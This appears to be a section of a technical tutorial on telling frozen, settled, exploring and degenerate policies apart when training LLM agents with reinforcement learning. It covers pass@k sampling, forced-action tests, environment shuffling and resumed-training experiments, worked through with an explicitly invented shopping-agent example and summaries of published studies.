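UNIPO's circular plot omits some steps to reduce clutter. Its method for choosing which steps to keep favours points that stand out, so the plot can make a run look more erratic than it was. Like any log, it also can't show whether an untried answer would have been better. Cho and colleagues illustrate its use with two hypothetical scenarios, one involving a professor and the other a researcher, and report no test with real users.

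### Instability after tool calls

Averages over tokens can hide problems that occur only in some contexts. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that call external tools and continue from the results. The team measured how much each token's probability had changed, using the absolute logarithm of a probability ratio, and tracked the 95th percentile separately for text before and after tool results. This value stayed stable or fell for text before tool results but grew steadily for text after them, while the overall loss, reward, entropy and divergence showed no matching change.

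For example, suppose 90% of tokens come before any tool result. If their average change falls from 0.020 to 0.015 while the average for the other 10% rises from 0.020 to 0.065, the overall average stays at 0.020.

Microsoft also tracks the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each token in the update. A hundred tokens of equal weight have an effective sample size of 100. If one token has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 60, because that token has a larger share of the total weight.

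The proposed explanation is that tool results lead the agent into situations where the reference policy gives its actions very low probabilities, which makes the ratios extreme. This doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, where extreme ratios to the reference model could act only through the reference penalty. The published experiments were small, and the post gives trends without full results. Still, restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports the link to tool results. The same split could help detect narrowing, since an agent might behave flexibly at the start of an episode and repeat itself only after an error message.

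### What to publish beside a plot

A plot is much easier to check if its authors also publish:

- the number of successes and attempts for each task at several checkpoints, so that readers can separate mastered tasks from hopeless ones
- the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded and the share in which every attempt failed
- the unsmoothed curve for every training seed, including runs that crashed, and the number of times each model was tested
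- the units of the horizontal axis, the smoothing window, the sampling temperature and the maximum episode length, with the step at which any of them changed
- for heat maps, the raw counts, bin boundaries and colour scale
- for projections and slices, the settings and random seeds, the range of the changes, and distances or rewards measured without the projection
- complete rollouts chosen by a fixed rule, such as the first success and first failure on each of ten random tasks at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint

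## Tests that tell a frozen policy from a healthy one

Suppose a shopping agent has succeeded on 60% of its requests for the last 300 updates, and after each search it nearly always buys the first product listed. (All figures for this agent are invented.) The policy is frozen if the model could do better but more training under the same settings doesn't help, so a diagnosis needs evidence on both points. It makes sense to start with the tests that are easiest to run.

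### Sorting the results by task

The training logs already contain eight attempts at each of the last 200 requests. Every attempt succeeded on 110 requests, every attempt failed on 70, and about half succeeded on the other 20. The average success rate is therefore about (110 + 10)/200 = 60%. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every request, 98% of the groups would contain both successes and failures. Only 10% do, so the Advantage Collapse Rate is 90% and GRPO gets almost no signal.

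This test needs no extra compute, but it can raise false alarms because eight straight failures are common on tasks with a 10% success rate. Luck alone can also produce mixed groups. Sorting is mainly useful for deciding where to look next. For example, the first listing might have been the wrong product in 61 of the 70 failed requests.

### Sampling the checkpoint many more times

A researcher can load the saved model and run 128 attempts at each of the 70 failed requests, or 8,960 attempts in all, without any training. The usual summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeeded, the standard unbiased estimate is

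$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 128 attempts, pass@1 is 1.6%, pass@8 is 12.2% and pass@64 is 75.2%. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

Suppose the shopping agent succeeds at least once on 14 of the 70 requests, while the same model before reinforcement learning succeeds at least once on 49. Training has made some good purchases much rarer. But an agent that picked at random among ten products would almost certainly buy the right one at least once in 128 attempts, without any skill at choosing. Pass@k also counts a request as solved if any attempt succeeds, and a real shopper can't tell in advance which attempt that will be. Pass@k can show that a behaviour still occurs, but it doesn't estimate the average success rate the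 model could reach.

Reading the rare correct solutions helps rule out lucky guesses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for the hardest school arithmetic problems their models solved. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the SPA method, object that pass@k can change because of the sampling temperature or correlation between rollouts, rather than wider coverage of useful states. For example, if an agent takes the only successful action 1% of the time, its pass@8 is 8%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises that action's probability to 9% and pass@8 to 54% without changing the model's parameters. Rollouts are correlated if, for example, eight attempts on slippery ice share the same sequence of random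 slips, and they then count as fewer than eight independent trials.

Sampling again at a higher temperature takes little compute and can reveal alternatives the policy has suppressed. If a shopping agent solves 18 of 70 requests at the higher temperature instead of 14, but its invalid commands rise from 1% to 9%, raising the temperature alone won't fix the frozen policy.

### Does reinforcement learning shrink what a model can solve?

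Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

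The study concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, while losing the ability to solve some others. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's closed only part of the gap between them, so less random sampling doesn't fully explain the loss. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped slightly. A reference penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

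One reply is that these runs were too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) agrees that researchers often stop too early, after a few hundred steps. But length alone can't be the answer, because pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run got worse as training went on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands coverage.

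Pass@$k$ results may differ between agents and models that answer in one go. If a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and pass@128 is only 12%. Raising each step to 90% brings single-attempt success to 35% and pass@128 to nearly 100%. The agent then appears to have gained a new ability at any practical $k$, even though it has learned no new action.

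Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 and the GRPO-trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. This is weak evidence of expansion, because a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. A question that a model solves 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

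The comparison with imitation is stronger. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the 100. The GRPO model solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. In this case, reinforcement learning did not narrow the agent's searches. The GRPO model used 45.5 distinct search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the original model and 14.7 for the imitating copy.

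Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of the original models up to $k=128$ in programming, tool use, database queries and FrozenLake. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in some of their games. The table shows their results before and after PPO training:

| Model and game | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
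|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sokoban | 16.3 → 25.6% | 47.3 → 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, FrozenLake | 17.2 → 22.1% | 49.2 → 30.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Sokoban | 8.3 → 21.2% | 33.2 → 39.8% |

In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures rose. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the game's text is to the model. The two teams disagree about FrozenLake, but Zhu and colleagues used larger models and non-slippery ice. The result also depends on when the test is run. In one of Chen and colleagues' Sokoban runs, pass@k rose for the first 400 steps, even at $k=1{,}024$, and then declined.

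A fall in pass@k is a good reason to find out how useful the lost behaviour is, but it isn't inevitable, and it doesn't prove that a policy is frozen.

### Forcing a different action

A forced-action test takes the agent to a chosen state $s$, makes it take an action $a'$ that it normally avoids, and lets it continue on its own. The estimated benefit is

$$\hat D=\hat Q(s,a')-\hat Q(s,a)$$

where $a$ is the habitual action and $\hat Q$ is the share of continuations that succeed.

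For the shopping agent, the researcher picks 400 new requests and forces the agent to open the second listing and return to the results before it goes on. Success is 71%, compared with 60% when the agent follows its habit, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points. Because the extra steps alone might help, the researcher also runs a control that forces the agent to open the *first* listing and return. Success in the control is 61%, so most of the benefit comes from seeing a second product. The three conditions use 1,200 attempts in total.

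A negative result is harder to interpret. In the simplified kitchen described earlier, going straight to the countertop was the best opening move, but the agent hadn't learned how to finish from there, so forcing only that move would make the move look useless. Forcing several steps in a row, or letting a stronger agent finish the attempt, would help to show whether the move itself is bad. The experimenter also has to replace the reasoning before the forced command, or the agent may continue with a plan that contradicts what it just did.

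Zhu and colleagues ran a version of this test with deliberately bad actions. In FrozenLake they forced a move that took the agent further from the goal, and in the programming task they had a small model damage the agent's code. Trained agents recovered more often than the original models, succeeding in 51.3% of cases against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. But at ordinary states, the trained agent chose the better next action less than half the time. An agent that recovers like this is doing more than replaying a memorised route, but it may still miss a better route.

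Some training methods already branch attempts partway through, which reduces the computation needed for such comparisons. Tree-GRPO, described in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), runs a few complete attempts, picks steps at random and generates new endings from them. A branch takes about half as much computation as a full attempt on average, so one full attempt with two branches gives three results for the computation of two full attempts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method beat ordinary sampling on a quarter of the budget. Ji and colleagues warn that starting with too few separate attempts narrows exploration, because branches share their early steps.

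In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that token entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns a result. Their method, ARPO, adds branches when that rise is large enough. It outperformed methods that sample whole attempts while using half as many tool calls in training.

Neither method replaces a forced action, because both sample their branches from the current policy. If the shopping agent buys the first listing 99.9% of the time, eight branches from the results page will almost always all buy it too. ARPO could also avoid branching from that page, since a frozen agent may be most certain where its habit is wrong.

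### Changing the environment

Another test is to make the habit fail by shuffling the ten listings, so that the right product is equally likely to be in any position. An agent that reads the listings should still succeed about 60% of the time. The shopping agent's success rate drops to 10%, which shows that it relies on position.

An agent whose score falls when the listings are shuffled isn't necessarily frozen. If the first listing were right 98% of the time in the real shop, buying it unread would be sensible, and shuffling would still ruin the agent's score. Shuffling may also make the task harder for every agent, so the researcher should run another agent through the same test for comparison, as Ye and colleagues did with their altered ALFWorld rooms.

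Cutting the number of turns tests a different habit, that of relying on later corrections. Zhu and colleagues found that much of the advantage of GRPO disappeared when they did this. They also trained agents with *BudgetMix*, which gives each group a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns and tells the agent what it is. These are pass@8 scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Task and turns allowed | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
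|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Programming, 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Programming, 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

The programming task can in principle be solved in one turn, so impossible problems don't explain the low scores at 25% of the turns. Averaged over four tasks, two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat the ordinary agents by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, but by only about 1.3 with the full number, which the ordinary agents had trained with. Whether a policy counts as settled therefore depends on which conditions the user cares about.

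### Resuming training with one setting changed

The most direct test is to continue training several copies of the saved checkpoint, one with the old settings and each of the others with a single change. The unchanged copy is essential because any later improvement could otherwise be due to the extra training. The unchanged copy's learning rate must also be high enough to change the model.

The closest published example comes from *Scaling Up RL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles, with a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. When they extended the first run, its score on competitive programming dropped sharply. They then went back and reset the run, making the current policy the new reference model and clearing the optimizer's memory of past gradients. Scores rose again with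 the other settings unchanged. They concluded that the penalty had come to dominate the updates.

The contrast between the extended run and the reset run is good evidence that the problem was the training setup, not the model's limits. It doesn't show which of the two resets mattered. Later stages added new data, a penalty for unfinished answers and larger groups, so the final gains can't all be due to resets. *Scaling Up RL* doesn't report pass@k at large $k$, so its results can't settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues.

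The team tested temperature more cleanly. Early in training, a temperature of 0.6 gave higher rewards than 1.2 at first, but it then became unstable and 1.2 overtook it. Late in training, the higher temperature again did better. The team cautions that these results may not hold for other models, and that a high temperature only delays the fall in entropy.

For the shopping agent, suppose each version trains for 200 more updates with three seeds:

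| Resumed training | Success without any forcing |
|---|---|
| Same settings | 61% |
| Higher temperature | 62% |
| Two of eight attempts must open a second listing | 79% |

In the last version, the update treats the forced command like any other, so the agent can learn to issue it without being forced. The shortfall is about 18 points, and more of the same training didn't reduce it. With 16 groups of eight attempts per update, the nine runs need 230,400 attempts, nearly 200 times as many as the forced-action test needs.

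If the higher temperature had been the only change tested, the agent would have looked settled. When one change doesn't help, others still might. Damage can also remain after its cause is gone, as in Wang's collapsed ALFWorld run.

### Training an agent to decide when to explore

A larger change is to reward exploration itself. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, first tried just telling trained phone agents to try alternatives in unfamiliar situations. Success fell in 8 of 12 comparisons. Their method, exploration-aware policy optimization (EAPO), instead has the agent write down what it wants to find out and keep a memory of what it has seen. A learned function $q$ estimates how useful these notes are for succeeding from the current state. The exploration reward is

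$$R_{\text{explore}}=\max\{q(\text{notes now}),\ \gamma^2 q(\text{notes plus the new state})\}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, exploring increases this reward only if it makes the notes at least 23% more useful, which discourages further exploration once the agent knows enough. EAPO also compares each action only with others taken from the same state after the same number of earlier visits. Without this rule, both exploration and success rose and then collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a teacher model's examples how to undo a step.

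These are success rates, with the best of the four other training methods in the comparison:

| Environment | Best other method | EAPO, smallest model | EAPO, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.3% | 58.5% | 76.0% |
| WebShop | 47.7% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 61.8% | 76.4% | 82.1% |
| OSWorld (computer) | 55.6% | 50.3% | 64.3% |

The gains at 8 billion parameters are large, but the baselines may be weak. GRPO scored 46.1% on ALFWorld in this study, while Feng and colleagues reported 77.6% with an older 7-billion-parameter model, higher than EAPO's best result. Hua and colleagues report about 30% extra training time in one place and under 15% in another, and their agents take up to ten more steps per episode. Because EAPO adds a teacher, a memory and extra steps, its lead doesn't show that the GRPO agents were frozen in the narrow sense. The same models might not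 have reached those scores if only the training settings had changed.

### Four cases and their signatures

The table below synthesizes the evidence in the preceding sections. Nobody has measured how often it misclassifies runs whose true condition is known. "Degenerate" means that the agent has lost basic competence and, for example, writes garbled commands.

| Measure | Settled | Frozen | Still exploring | Degenerate |
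|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance within groups | low, mostly all-success groups, unless luck matters | often low, with persistent all-failure groups | many mixed groups, or rare successes on hard tasks | often zero at the minimum reward |
| Action entropy | low | low | usually higher, but low if the agent searches in a fixed order | often high or erratic |
| Input dependence | usually high if tasks need different actions | high or low | usually high | usually low |
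| State-action coverage | flat, includes what the tasks need | flat, misses useful actions | still growing | many invalid or repeated actions |
| Forced better action | none found | success rises if the agent can continue | success may rise | little effect, because the agent can't continue |
| Resumed training, same settings | no change | no change | improves | no recovery, or further decline |
| Resumed training, one change | little gain | improves if the change addresses the cause | may improve faster | may need an earlier checkpoint |

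The shopping agent's action entropy is close to zero, and it opens 1.1 of the ten listings on average. Its input dependence is high (a retrieval accuracy of 88%) because its reasoning repeats the details of each request, but it ignores those details when it buys. The tests in the first four rows can't distinguish it from a healthy agent in a shop where the other listings are no better, but the forced second listing and the resumed run at 79% show that it is frozen under its original settings, at least over 200 updates.
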